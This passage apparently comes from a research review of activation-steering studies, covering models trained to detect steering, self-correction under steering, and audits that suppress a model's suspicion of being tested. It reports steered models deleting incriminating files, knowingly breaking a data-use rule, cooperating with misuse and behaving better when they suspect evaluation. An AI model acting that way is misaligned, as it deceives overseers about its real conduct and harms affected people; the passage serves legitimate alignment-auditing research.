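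A direct test would retrain the seven models twice, once without the noise examples and once with those examples labeled "yes". If the models still missed random and dissimilar vectors, the narrowness would come from the models or the concept vectors rather than the labels. Fonseca Rivera and Africa report neither version. Until someone runs them, an auditor shouldn't assume that a model with different training would miss the same vectors.

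### From different vectors to one answer

To see how the trained Gemma 2 9B detects an injection, the researchers compared its activations with and without steering at layer 28 of 42. They tracked the difference from there to the last layer. They averaged the last-layer differences over many training concepts and called the result the *detection direction*. For 18 concepts outside the training set, the difference's cosine similarity with this direction rose steadily from about 0.2 at layer 28 to about 0.75 at the last layer.

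The researchers describe this as a gradual rotation towards one shared direction. Each vector does rotate, but no single rotation applied to all of them could make them converge, because rotation preserves the angles between vectors. Adding the same vector to each can make their directions more similar. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a cosine similarity of 0.96.

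Some convergence is also unavoidable once the training has succeeded. The model has to begin almost every steered answer by claiming to have detected steering, whatever the concept, so the activations just before that answer must have something in common. The gradual convergence over many layers, with no sudden jump at any one of them, is more informative.

The researchers then tested whether a simple formula could predict the difference at the last layer from the injected vector *v*. They used an *affine map*,

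predicted difference = *Av* + *b*

where the matrix *A* can stretch and turn the vector and *b* is a constant. They fitted it to 140 concepts. For 28 others, the prediction had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true difference. Simply rescaling *v* gave 0.44, and using only a constant gave 0.31.

The last of these figures is hard to reconcile with the earlier measurement. The best constant prediction is the average difference, and the researchers defined the detection direction the same way, so the constant's similarity should be close to 0.75. The two measurements may have used different prompts or strengths, but the paper doesn't report any such difference. If the constant alone reached 0.75, the matrix would add much less than the comparison suggests.

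In a further test, the researchers left layers 28 to 40 unsteered and added the predicted difference at the last layer. The probability of a report was 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 with ordinary steering. Adding the original steering vector there gave only 0.326, and adding noise gave 0.309, both slightly below the level with no injection. So the intermediate layers have to transform the steering vector before it pushes the model towards saying "yes".

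This test shows that the prediction is accurate enough to produce the right answer, but it shows little about how those layers compute that answer, because almost nothing remains to compute after the last one. Switching off the five most important attention heads in any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%. Detection almost disappeared only when the researchers held the attention outputs of all the layers from 29 to 41 at their unsteered values. They conclude that detection is spread over many layers instead of depending on a small circuit.

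That looks different from Gemma 3 27B, where a single MLP layer had a large effect and individual attention layers had little. But the experiments on Gemma 2 9B switched off attention heads, not MLPs, so they could have missed a similar mechanism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes the gradual convergence as consistent with its own account, in which many evidence carriers act on a shared set of gates.

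The researchers also fitted an affine map to the original Gemma 2 9B, and it predicted new concepts almost as well as the trained model's map (0.79 against 0.83). The two maps sent vectors in different directions, and the prediction from the original model's map did not trigger a report in the trained model. The researchers think training redirected an existing computation. That is plausible, but the good fit in the original model may only mean that its later layers pass on moderate changes roughly linearly, whether or not the model can use those changes to detect anything.

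### Steering still works on models that detect it

A model that recognises steering could use this to correct its answers. To test whether the trained models did so, the researchers took 150 questions from PopQA, a collection of factual questions, and paired each correct answer with a plausible wrong one. They then steered five models towards the wrong answers, at strengths from 4 to 32, and counted how often each model gave the wrong answer it was steered towards.

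| Model | Steered to the wrong answer before training | Steered to the wrong answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Steering succeeded more often on every trained model than on its original version, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This is good evidence that training a model to report steering doesn't automatically make it resistant. It is weaker evidence that the trained models are more susceptible to steering, because many of the original models' answers were incoherent at high strengths. At α = 32, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained models remained fluent.

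An incoherent answer counts as a failure of steering, even though it is hardly a sign that the model resisted. Suppose steering produces the chosen wrong answer in a third of coherent answers, both before and after training. If 55% of the original model's answers are incoherent, its overall rate is only 15%, compared with 33% for a trained model that is always coherent. That 18-point gap would come entirely from the difference in coherence. It would be fairer to compare only coherent answers, or to use steering strengths at which both models stay coherent.

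Loss of knowledge could also explain part of the gap. Gemma 2 9B had the largest increase and severe losses on MMLU and GSM8K, and a model should be easier to push towards a wrong answer if it has lost the knowledge needed for the right one. The published comparison starts at α = 4, so it doesn't show how often the models gave these wrong answers without steering. Qwen 2.5 32B detected more injections than Gemma and had a much smaller increase, which counts against Fonseca Rivera and Africa's suggestion that better detection may itself increase susceptibility. They based that suggestion on Gemma having the strongest detection.

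The researchers also steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards complying with 100 harmful requests. As α rose from 0 to 32, the original model's compliance rose from 1% to 19%, and the trained model's from 23% to 55%. The trained model was clearly less safe with or without steering, and most of the final 36-point gap existed before any steering. Whether steering had a larger effect on the trained model depends on how one measures it. Steering added 32 percentage points to the trained model's compliance and 18 to the original's, but it multiplied the odds of compliance by about 4 in the trained model and about 23 in the original. The factor of 23 is very uncertain because the original model complied with only one request before steering.

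Fonseca Rivera and Africa offer two explanations. The first is that the detection signal leads to a report but doesn't affect how the model computes other answers. This fits the training, which rewarded the models for correct reports and never for correct answers under steering. But the researchers measured reports and resistance in separate trials, with different questions and vectors. They didn't ask the models whether they noticed being steered towards a wrong answer, so some of the failures to resist may be failures to detect.

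Their second explanation is that fine-tuning itself weakened the models' safeguards, as earlier studies have found even for small amounts of harmless training. The rise in compliance without steering supports this. An easy test would be to train another copy of Qwen 2.5 32B on the ordinary instructions alone. If its compliance also rose to about 23%, learning to detect steering would not be the cause. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests a more specific possibility, that refusal and detection conflict. In Gemma 3 27B, removing the refusal direction increased detection, and here training for detection reduced refusals. Both results are consistent with such a conflict, but they come from different models and could have different causes.

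The researchers think a model would probably need explicit training to answer correctly despite an injection, and they leave open whether this training would interfere with detection. They had difficulty keeping models fluent when they tried to train them to reject steering. Even so, they don't expect the gap between detection and resistance to persist in sufficiently advanced models.

Their data neither support nor refute this expectation. The factual test did not include Llama 3 70B. Four of its five models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the largest, Qwen 2.5 32B, had the second-largest increase in successful steering. A better reason to take the expectation seriously is that the related Llama 3.3 70B sometimes corrects itself while steered, without any training to detect or resist steering.

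## Llama 3.3 70B correcting itself while steered

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B away from the question it was answering. The model sometimes stopped, wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to the question while the steering continued. Nobody had told it about the steering. They call this *endogenous steering resistance* because it comes from the model itself. The behaviour is rare, and the best evidence suggests the model starts again mainly because of the odd text it has already written, not because it detects the change in its activations.

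### How the experiment produces and scores a restart

The researchers used 38 everyday requests, such as how to organise a closet or solve a quadratic equation. For each answer, they picked a sparse autoencoder feature unrelated to the request and added its vector at layer 33 of 80 for every token the model generated. They left out features with abstract labels, because models have trouble recognising the effects of abstract steering as abnormal.

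Steering hardly changes an answer if it is too weak and produces gibberish if it is too strong, so the researchers tuned the strength for each feature until the model's first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, divided each answer into attempts and scored each attempt on how well it answered the request and avoided the unrelated topic. It counted a new attempt only if the answer contained explicit words such as "Wait, that's not right." The resistance rate is the share of all answers in which the model started again and improved its score.

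In one example, the researchers asked the model to explain how to calculate probability while steering it towards a feature for human body positions. It wrote that the method depends on the position of the body, and told the reader to stand with crossed arms and count how often they felt a "zap". After a similar passage about sitting, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", apologised and explained probability properly. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75. The second lost points partly because it mentioned Snell's law, an irrelevant law about how light bends.

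The method misses silent recoveries, in which an answer drifts back to the topic without comment. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge for these, but a human who rated 40 of the same answers often disagreed with it. Of the 28 answers that the judge scored above 7 out of 10 for recovery, the human scored only a quarter above 5. The rates below therefore cover only restarts that the model announced.

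### How often it happens

Llama 3.3 70B restarted 7.4% of its 4,877 steered answers and improved its score in 3.8%, so about half of the restarts helped. The resistance rate was below 1% for Llama 3.1 8B and for Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a second kind of vector, made from the activations for random Wikipedia article titles minus their mean. The resistance rate was 3.6% (about 10 of 278 answers), nearly the same as in the main experiment. The main experiment steered at layer 33 with vectors from a layer 50 sparse autoencoder, which might not have represented the same concepts at layer 33. The researchers computed the Wikipedia vectors at layer 33 itself, so the similar rate rules out this concern.

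The 3.8% rate depends on tuning the steering strength for each feature. When the researchers applied the same strength to all features, the rate peaked at 1.0%, about two of the 226 answers at that strength. An auditor who uses one strength for many vectors should therefore expect even fewer visible restarts.

Larger models have been harder to steer in some tests, but a model can be hard to steer without recognising that anything is wrong. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that steering had less effect on larger Llama 2 models, perhaps because the extra computation after the steered layer outweighs the vector's effect. In a small test on Gemma 3, described in the forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, the largest models became incoherent before steering could make them call a caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The post's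 author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly.

It is also hard to compare Llama 3.3 70B fairly with the smaller models. The researchers steered it at layer 33, 41% of the way through the network, but steered Llama 3.1 8B 59% of the way through, so the larger model had more layers left to recover. They chose layer 33 partly because the resistance was easier to interpret there. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training.

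### The same text without the steering

The model might restart because it detects that its activations have changed, or because it reads its own paragraph about standing positions and recognises that this doesn't answer a question about probability. To separate these two causes, McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the openings of steered, off-topic answers as the start of its own answer and let it continue. The model's activations were unaltered, so any restart had to be a response to the text.

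| How the model produced the answer | Answers | Started again | Restarts that improved the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, after 500 off-topic characters | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, same requests | not reported | 2–3% | about 50% |

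The off-topic text caused restarts even without steering. The steered rate of 2–3% is a somewhat unfair comparison, because the researchers needed long off-topic openings and so left out requests on which the model had corrected itself early. But the unsteered model restarted in roughly 11% of all 678 answers, so it did at least about as well even against the 7.4% from the main experiment. Its restarts also succeeded more often, which is unsurprising because steering was no longer pushing it off topic.

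If the model also detected the steering directly, the steered runs should have had extra restarts. There is no sign of any, although steering could have caused some restarts and prevented others. It would help to continue the same openings with and without steering, and to count restarts when the model is steered but its text so far is on topic.

Other results also suggest that the model is responding to the text. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes "surprisingly robust" self-correction in the unsteered Llama 3.3 70B after researchers inserted errors into its reasoning. When McKenzie and colleagues told the steered model to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the resistance rate rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. Telling it that a feature with a given label was steering its answer, and that it should ignore this,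 helped less.

McKenzie and colleagues also had another model write answers that wandered off topic, admitted the mistake and then returned to the question. In one, an explanation of how to add fractions turned into a passage about Roman aqueducts. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the corrections, mixed with ordinary answers. They report on their project page that this raised the model's resistance rate from 0.4% to 18.3%, although the training involved no steering. The model restarted much more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same.

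### Staying on topic after the restart

A restart only helps if the model then stays on topic while the steering is still pushing it away. A few on-topic sentences might be enough, because a language model tends to continue a text the way it began. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 episodes of resistance by giving the steered model an on-topic opening of matched length and scoring what it wrote next.

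| What the steered model continued from | Average score |
|---|---|
| No opening | 8.7 |
| Supplied on-topic opening | 30.4 |
| Its own restart | 54.5 |

The supplied opening helped, but the model did much better after its own restart. The lay summary of *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* concludes that ordinary text continuation can't fully explain how the model stays on topic.

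That conclusion is less certain than the one about the restart itself, because the 447 episodes appear to include only successful restarts. In the main experiment, about half of restarts didn't improve the answer. If those failures scored around 8.7, the average over all restarts would be about 32, only slightly above the 30.4 with a supplied opening. The failures may have scored higher, but leaving them out could explain much of the gap.

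The text before the two continuations also differed. After its own restart, the model could still read the off-topic passage and its remark that this was a mistake, and both may have helped it avoid the steered topic. A transformer has no separate memory for storing a decision to resist. It carries forward only the text and the activations it computed for that text, including the effects of steering. A better test would insert "Wait, I made a mistake!" into steered answers that the model had not corrected itself. If the model then stayed on topic as well as it did after its own restarts, with failures counted in both groups, the inserted words would be enough to explain the recovery.

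### Features linked to restarts

To look for a mechanism, the researchers paired unsteered answers with the wrong requests, such as an explanation of composting with a question about square roots. They found 26 features whose activity differed between these pairs and the correct ones. Setting all 26 to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers and successful resistance from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts scored about the same as before (27.4 against 26.3), so the change didn't just weaken the steering. Removing random features that were equally active left the resistance rate at 4.2%, slightly above the original.

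These features therefore contribute to the behaviour, but most of it remains without them. Eighteen were more active on the mismatched pairs and eight on the correct ones, and many of the differences were tiny, so the features don't form a clean detector of off-topic text. On 20 new requests, removing only the eight reduced resistance from 5.0% to 2.9%, and removing only the eighteen reduced it to 3.3%. With about 240 answers per condition, that is a drop from 12 successes to 7 or 8, which is weak evidence about which group matters more.

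In 146 successful episodes, the features were on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic passage as in answers that were right the first time. Their activity began to fall before the model wrote its correction, then settled at 2.1 times the normal level. This fits a process that monitors the answer, but the comparison didn't include off-topic answers that the model never corrected. The features might be just as active in those answers, which would mean they track off-topic text but don't determine whether the model corrects it. The researchers found the features using mismatched texts and no steering, so the features' role in restarts is further evidence that the model responds to what it has written.

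### Detecting an intervention through the model's own output

Each word that a steered model writes becomes part of its input for the next word. If an audit lets the model write at length, its own text can provide evidence of the steering, even if no part of the network can distinguish steered activations from natural ones. Keeping the activations close to natural ones doesn't remove this evidence if the steering still produces text that the model would not normally write.

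The restarts don't show that Llama 3.3 70B infers that somebody has interfered. In the probability example, it called the passage its own mistake. Whether it makes that inference may not matter much for an audit. If a steered model begins to misbehave, reads what it has written and returns to its usual conduct, the auditor may record good behaviour that was prompted by the odd text.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a process in the closely related Llama 3.1 70B that might support such a comparison. They asked the model to think of a food, started its answer with "Haggis is", and then asked whether somebody had supplied the opening. The model usually reported that somebody had. They then replaced its cached results for the question with those for "Describe haggis", so that the opening matched what the model would have planned to write. Across five topics, the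 probability of reporting a supplied opening fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four topics and 0.16 in the fifth.

The model thus seems to compare its answer with a plan it stored while reading the question. McKenzie and colleagues describe steering only the tokens the model generated, so what it stored from the question was probably intact and available for comparison. Nobody has tested whether restarts depend on this comparison.

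Newer models can also recognise text that someone else has inserted into their answers. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as indie games or blockbusters, then inserted text into its answers that favoured the other option. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on their position, and never denied writing its own text. It often returned to its usual preference without recognising the insertion, or recognised the insertion but still followed it. An unfamiliar style mainly made models more likely to deny writing the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly made them return to their usual one.

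A steered model writes its own text, so its style may show little sign of the steering, but the content can still conflict with what the model would normally say or do. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the model may then change course without reporting anything. Models that only had to continue a conversation almost never remarked on a replaced passage, so the lack of a comment is weak evidence that the text had no effect.

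This route is unreliable, since Llama 3.3 70B failed to restart in 88% of cases even after 2,000 off-topic characters. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a more general blind spot, averaging 64.5%, in which models miss errors in their own output that they catch in outside text. The restart experiments also used concrete, irrelevant topics that make an answer obviously wrong. Steering with something abstract, such as the idea of being tested, might not produce any strange sentences. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering towards harmful content or other safety-relevant behaviour.

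Models may also act against steering without saying so. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes an experiment in which OLMo 2 32B had a tool that removed the steering. The model used it on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with about 7% for random directions and 4–5% for positive steering. In one such turn, it also wrote that it had no personal experiences. An auditor who looked only for a verbal report would have missed the tool use.

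The opening-text control is useful to auditors because it doesn't require a theory of how the model detects anything. After a steered run, the auditor can cut the transcript at some point and have the same model continue it without steering. If the unsteered model often objects to the text or abandons the course of action, good behaviour late in the steered run may be a reaction to the transcript. The auditor can then score behaviour before and after that point separately, or use shorter tasks so that the model has less of its own steered text to read.

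## Steering away a model's suspicion that it is being tested

Some developers steer a model away from the suspicion that it is being tested, then check whether it behaves worse. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* gives one reason to run such audits: simple classifiers could use Llama 3.3 70B's activations to tell test prompts from real ones, and they classified current safety tests as tests.

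A good test result can be very weak evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment, according to the AI newsletter Transformer. OpenAI also lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its alignment tests.

A model can become better at recognising tests while mentioning them less, so counting its mentions is a poor measure of how often it suspects a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from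 11.0%.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The file-deletion scenario from the introduction is one of 100 that give the model an opportunity for misconduct. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in more than 80 of them and never misbehaved. Anthropic then suppressed one test-related representation at a time. Some were sparse autoencoder features, and four were differences between the model's activations on two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

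All the vectors made the model voice suspicion less often. Most led to misconduct in 5% of scenarios or fewer, and the most effective reached 8–9%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% without steering. As a control, Anthropic steered along ten random features of the same length, which reduced voiced suspicion less and caused no misconduct.

This is good evidence that misconduct isn't just a response to any disturbance, but ten random features is a small sample. Even if a quarter of all features caused misconduct, ten random picks would include none of them about 6% of the time. Anthropic also matched only the features for length. The vectors made from differences between prompts, including the one that led to the file deletion, varied in length, so the random features are a weaker control for them.

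The effect varied a lot by scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion in all 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but steering produced only one or a few cases of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of the same scenarios. In scenarios about financial crime, steering produced no misconduct. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on suspicion but is mostly genuine. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 from the same training run was more sensitive to the steering, and in some cases misbehaved more than Sonnet 4.

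Anthropic also steered the model during longer conversations in which another AI model acted as the auditor. Suppressing either of two representations increased several kinds of worrying behaviour more than steering with random features did. The model mostly became more willing to follow harmful instructions, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. In one conversation, it trained a content filter on user data marked "do not use" and wrote, "I'm explicitly violating the data governance policy by using this data." It evidently still understood the rule, so general confusion is a poor explanation for this case.

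The file deletion is harder to interpret, because the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it. Anthropic notes that this is unusual for misconduct without steering. It suggests that steering may have damaged the model's reasoning, or put the model into a mode in which it takes every available action without considering the ethics.

Anthropic also ran a check without steering. It collected 1,000 unsteered answers from the earlier version and looked at those that didn't mention a test. The activity of the test-related features predicted which of these answers contained misconduct only slightly better than chance. This is only a correlation, but it can't be an artefact of unnatural activations.

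### Claude Opus 4.6 and later models

Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 at every layer, at a strength of about a tenth of a typical activation's length. Stronger steering began to produce odd outputs. The controls were differences between neutral sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

Of the four test-related vectors, only the one that contrasts testing with conversation had a clear effect. It raised misbehaviour in the simulated conversations above the unsteered levels of Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but not above Sonnet 4.5's. Most of the increase was in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. Blackmail, research sabotage, framing people for crimes, sycophancy and help with deceiving users all stayed near zero.

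Anthropic offers two explanations, both of which fit the increase in misbehaviour. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to assist with misuse in realistic situations than its test results suggest. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse. In that case, it would also suspect a test when a real criminal asked for help, and steering disables a safeguard that would normally work.

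Steering didn't change the model's accuracy on two sets of biology questions. Anthropic included these questions to look for deliberate underperformance, but the unchanged accuracy is also evidence that steering at this strength didn't cause much general damage.

Steering might also stop a model from mentioning its suspicion without removing it. To check, Anthropic used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It applied the oracle to 50 random tokens from each answer in the blackmail scenario and counted an answer as suspicious if any description mentioned an evaluation. Steering almost eliminated stated suspicion, while the rate measured with the oracle fell substantially but stayed fairly high.

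That remaining rate is hard to interpret, because an answer counts as suspicious if the oracle mentions an evaluation for just one of 50 tokens. If the oracle wrongly mentioned an evaluation for 2% of tokens, 64% of answers would count as suspicious even if the model had no suspicion. The drop in the rate with steering is more informative, since false mentions should affect steered and unsteered answers about equally.

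Neither system card reports a check of whether the model noticed the steering. This matters because a model that noticed the interference could take it as further evidence of a test. Anthropic graded the oracle's descriptions for thoughts about evaluation, not about interference. It could check by asking the model about interference in separate trials, with and without the same steering. If the model said no, Anthropic would also have to look for a signal in later layers, because Gemma 3 27B can register an injection without reporting it.

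Anthropic had already used this method on Claude Opus 4.5, and it repeated the test on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, steering again increased cooperation with misuse and had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness had so far had "only modest behavioral effects". *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, recommends investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

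### Testing the method on a model with a known answer

Nobody knows how often Claude would delete incriminating files if it believed the situation was real. The misconduct seen in 8% of steered scenarios could therefore be an accurate estimate, an underestimate or an artefact of the steering. An experimenter can test the method only on a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known.

Hua and colleagues trained such a model in 2025. As Donnelly and colleagues describe it, the model wrote Python code with type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds, during evaluations but not in deployment. It treated any interaction with a fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. Hua and colleagues then steered it with the average difference in activations between 16 pairs of prompts, each pairing a description of deployment with one of evaluation. This made the model write fewer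 type hints, even when the prompt contained a sign that it was being evaluated.

The correct result here is code without type hints, so any type hint that remains is a failure of the method. Type hints also have nothing to do with refusing harmful requests, so a vector that only weakened refusals would fail this test, although it could produce a convincing increase in misconduct in Claude. An experimenter would still need control vectors, because steering could suppress type hints without changing the model's belief about its situation. The method could also work on a simple trained habit but fail on a model whose behaviour depends on suspicion in a more complicated way.

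In November 2026, Donnelly and colleagues introduced a model for testing the method on any subject. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to avoid mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. They then compared the effects of statements in the prompt and steering. For steering, they used the vector from Hua and colleagues, which was the most effective of those they tried that didn't reduce the model's performance. The table shows how often the symbol appeared.

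| Questions | No intervention | Told it is not an evaluation | Told it is in deployment | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 0.1% | 98.3% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9% | 0.5% | 97.9% | 79.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 63.2% | 0.9% | 61.0% | 37.9% |
| Real user conversations | 14.8% | 0.2% | 7.6% | 0.9% |

Telling the model plainly that this was not an evaluation removed almost all of the symbols, while steering left most of them in place on MMLU and TruthfulQA. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the symbol rate from 5.0% to 94.3%, while steering raised it to 40.8%. If steering doesn't change a model's behaviour, the reason may therefore be only that the model still suspects it is being tested.

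However, steering worked better than telling the model that it was in deployment. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be under evaluation, so this is a weaker statement than saying that the model isn't being tested. The stronger statement may also have worked partly because training taught the model a rule about evaluations. An ordinary model might not believe an auditor who says that nobody is testing it.

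Other changes to the prompt may avoid this problem. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing instructions for models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated evaluation awareness, even in capable models. An auditor who does this doesn't have to alter any activations.

Donnelly and colleagues also tested whether the steering vector could predict, from activations just before the model began to reason, whether the symbol would appear. Its median score across four sets of questions was 0.485, where guessing gives 0.5. A vector can therefore change behaviour without tracking the model's natural recognition of tests. In *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a similar direction in Llama 3.1 8B scored about 0.81, but it was classifying how the prompt framed the situation, not whether the model had recognised a test.

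None of the other methods was reliable either. The best activation oracle reached a median of 0.632. This is a reason to be cautious about the oracle results for Opus 4.6, although those involved a different model and oracle.

### Suppressing refusal by accident

A vector meant to remove suspicion may also weaken refusal directly. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) showed in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that even vectors for unrelated traits, such as openness, can do this. They steered six models and measured how often they complied with harmful requests, with and without simple jailbreaks. Some vectors raised the rate by up to 57 percentage points, and others lowered it by up to 50. With one of the jailbreaks, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect on compliance in five of the models, but almost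 none in the smallest model. Removing the part of each vector along the refusal direction reduced its effect on compliance.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues measured how much this matters for evaluation awareness in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (November 2026). They studied individual neurons in the MLPs of QwQ-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Neuron *j*, with activity *aⱼ*, adds *aⱼwⱼ* to the residual stream, where *wⱼ* is a fixed vector. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences in which the model mentioned being tested and the rest of its reasoning, then held each one at its average activity in the rest of the reasoning.

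Across QwQ-32B and three versions of OLMo 3, doing this to 5,000 neurons cut the rate of spoken suspicion from between 12.6% and 51.8% to at most 1.4%. In QwQ-32B, refusals fell too. Three things could explain this:

- The model no longer reads its own statement that it is being tested.
- The model suspects a test less, whether or not it says so.
- The neurons contribute directly to refusal, and the intervention removes that contribution.

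To isolate the direct contribution, Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention while leaving the refusal direction untouched. If Δ is the change in an MLP's output and *r* is the refusal direction with length 1, they replaced Δ with

Δ − (*r*·Δ)*r*

For example, if *r* = (1, 0) and Δ = (−3, 2), removing the part of Δ along *r* leaves (0, 2). Any difference in refusals between the two interventions must come from the part that was removed.

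On 440 harmful requests, this part accounted for 48–57% of the fall in refusals. The missing statements about tests accounted for 4–10%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The remaining 39–47% came from weaker unspoken suspicion or other internal changes. An auditor who attributed the whole fall to lost suspicion would therefore have overestimated the effect of that loss by about a factor of two or more.

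The exact share is uncertain. Feng and colleagues got 35% and 55% when they used a refusal direction from a single layer. They note that one direction may not capture everything that controls refusal, so the direct contribution could be larger. They changed neurons, whereas Anthropic added steering vectors, so the share may be very different for Claude.

Anthropic thought its vectors were unlikely to combine suspicion with ethical behaviour, because the prompts used to make them don't mention good or bad behaviour. The neuron study weakens that argument. Only 3 of the 147 sentences that Feng and colleagues used to find the neurons in QwQ-32B explicitly mentioned refusing, but the neurons still contributed to refusal. The results for Opus 4.6 also fit the explanation that the vectors combine the two, since the largest increases were in cooperation with misuse, where refusal matters most.

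A smaller intervention can reduce suspicion with little effect on refusal. When Feng and colleagues changed only 1,000 neurons on a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, the model's spoken suspicion fell significantly while refusals stayed near their original level. An auditor should therefore report results at several strengths, since a single strong setting can change both suspicion and refusal at once.

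### What a random vector can rule out

In the neuron study, changing random neurons reproduced part of the effect of changing test-related ones. On requests for which the model never mentioned a test, changing 30,000 test-related neurons reduced refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%. Changing the same number of random neurons in the same layers reduced them to 54.5%, about a fifth of that effect. Changing test-related neurons also lowered an internal measure of suspicion, taken before the model began to reason, by 1.98. Changing random neurons lowered it by 1.07, more than half as much.

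*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) cites a replication in a large open-weight model in which unrelated control vectors could match the effect of vectors designed to suppress evaluation awareness. This is a serious problem for the method, because an auditor then has no reason to attribute the change to lost suspicion.

Passing a random control doesn't rule out an accidental effect on refusal. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.014 with the refusal direction, so it barely affects refusal. A stronger control would have the same length and the same overlap with the refusal direction as the test-related vector, but no connection to testing. The auditor can also remove the refusal component from the test-related vector, as Li and colleagues did with theirs, and check how much of the misconduct remains.

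### Different suspicions with different effects

Even a vector that acts only on suspicion may affect some kinds of suspicion more than others. A model may suspect that it is being tested on its abilities, such as following complicated instructions, or on its willingness to refuse. Zhuang and Aranguri compared these two kinds of suspicion in Qwen3-32B, using 55 harmful requests that often made the model suspicious and generating 500 answers to each request.

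The model refused 34.7% of the time when it mentioned no test, 42.6% when it mentioned only a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned only a test of its safety. If these differences were causal, removing suspicion of an ability test would lower refusals by about 8 percentage points, and removing suspicion of a safety test by about 45. Two vectors that reduce overall suspicion by the same amount could then have very different effects on behaviour, depending on which kind of suspicion they remove.

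Steering with the vector from Hua and colleagues did change the mix of test types that answers mentioned. Among answers that still mentioned a test, the share that didn't specify what kind rose from 18.5% to 41.9%, while the other categories shrank. Zhuang and Aranguri caution that this doesn't show how steering affects any individual answer, because steering also changes which answers mention a test. They also inserted sentences about each kind of test into the model's reasoning to see whether this affected compliance, but their paper describes the direction of the effect inconsistently.

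Removing a model's suspicion that it is being tested need not make its behaviour worse. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the size and direction of the effect depended on the model and the task. Steering models towards test awareness made them more likely to comply with harmful tasks that the prompt presented as hypothetical. An auditor who suppressed awareness on such tasks could make a model look safer than it does in tests without steering.

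### A weakness that ordinary tests missed

Interventions can also reveal problems that ordinary tests miss. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye et al., June 2026) compared three small models with altered versions that had a hidden weakness. Neither ordinary safety tests nor a classifier that read the models' unmodified activations distinguished the altered versions from the originals. The researchers then searched for small changes to the activations that would make each model comply with harmful requests.

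| Model | Original, undisturbed | Altered, undisturbed | Original, perturbed | Altered, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 0% | 3% | 54% |
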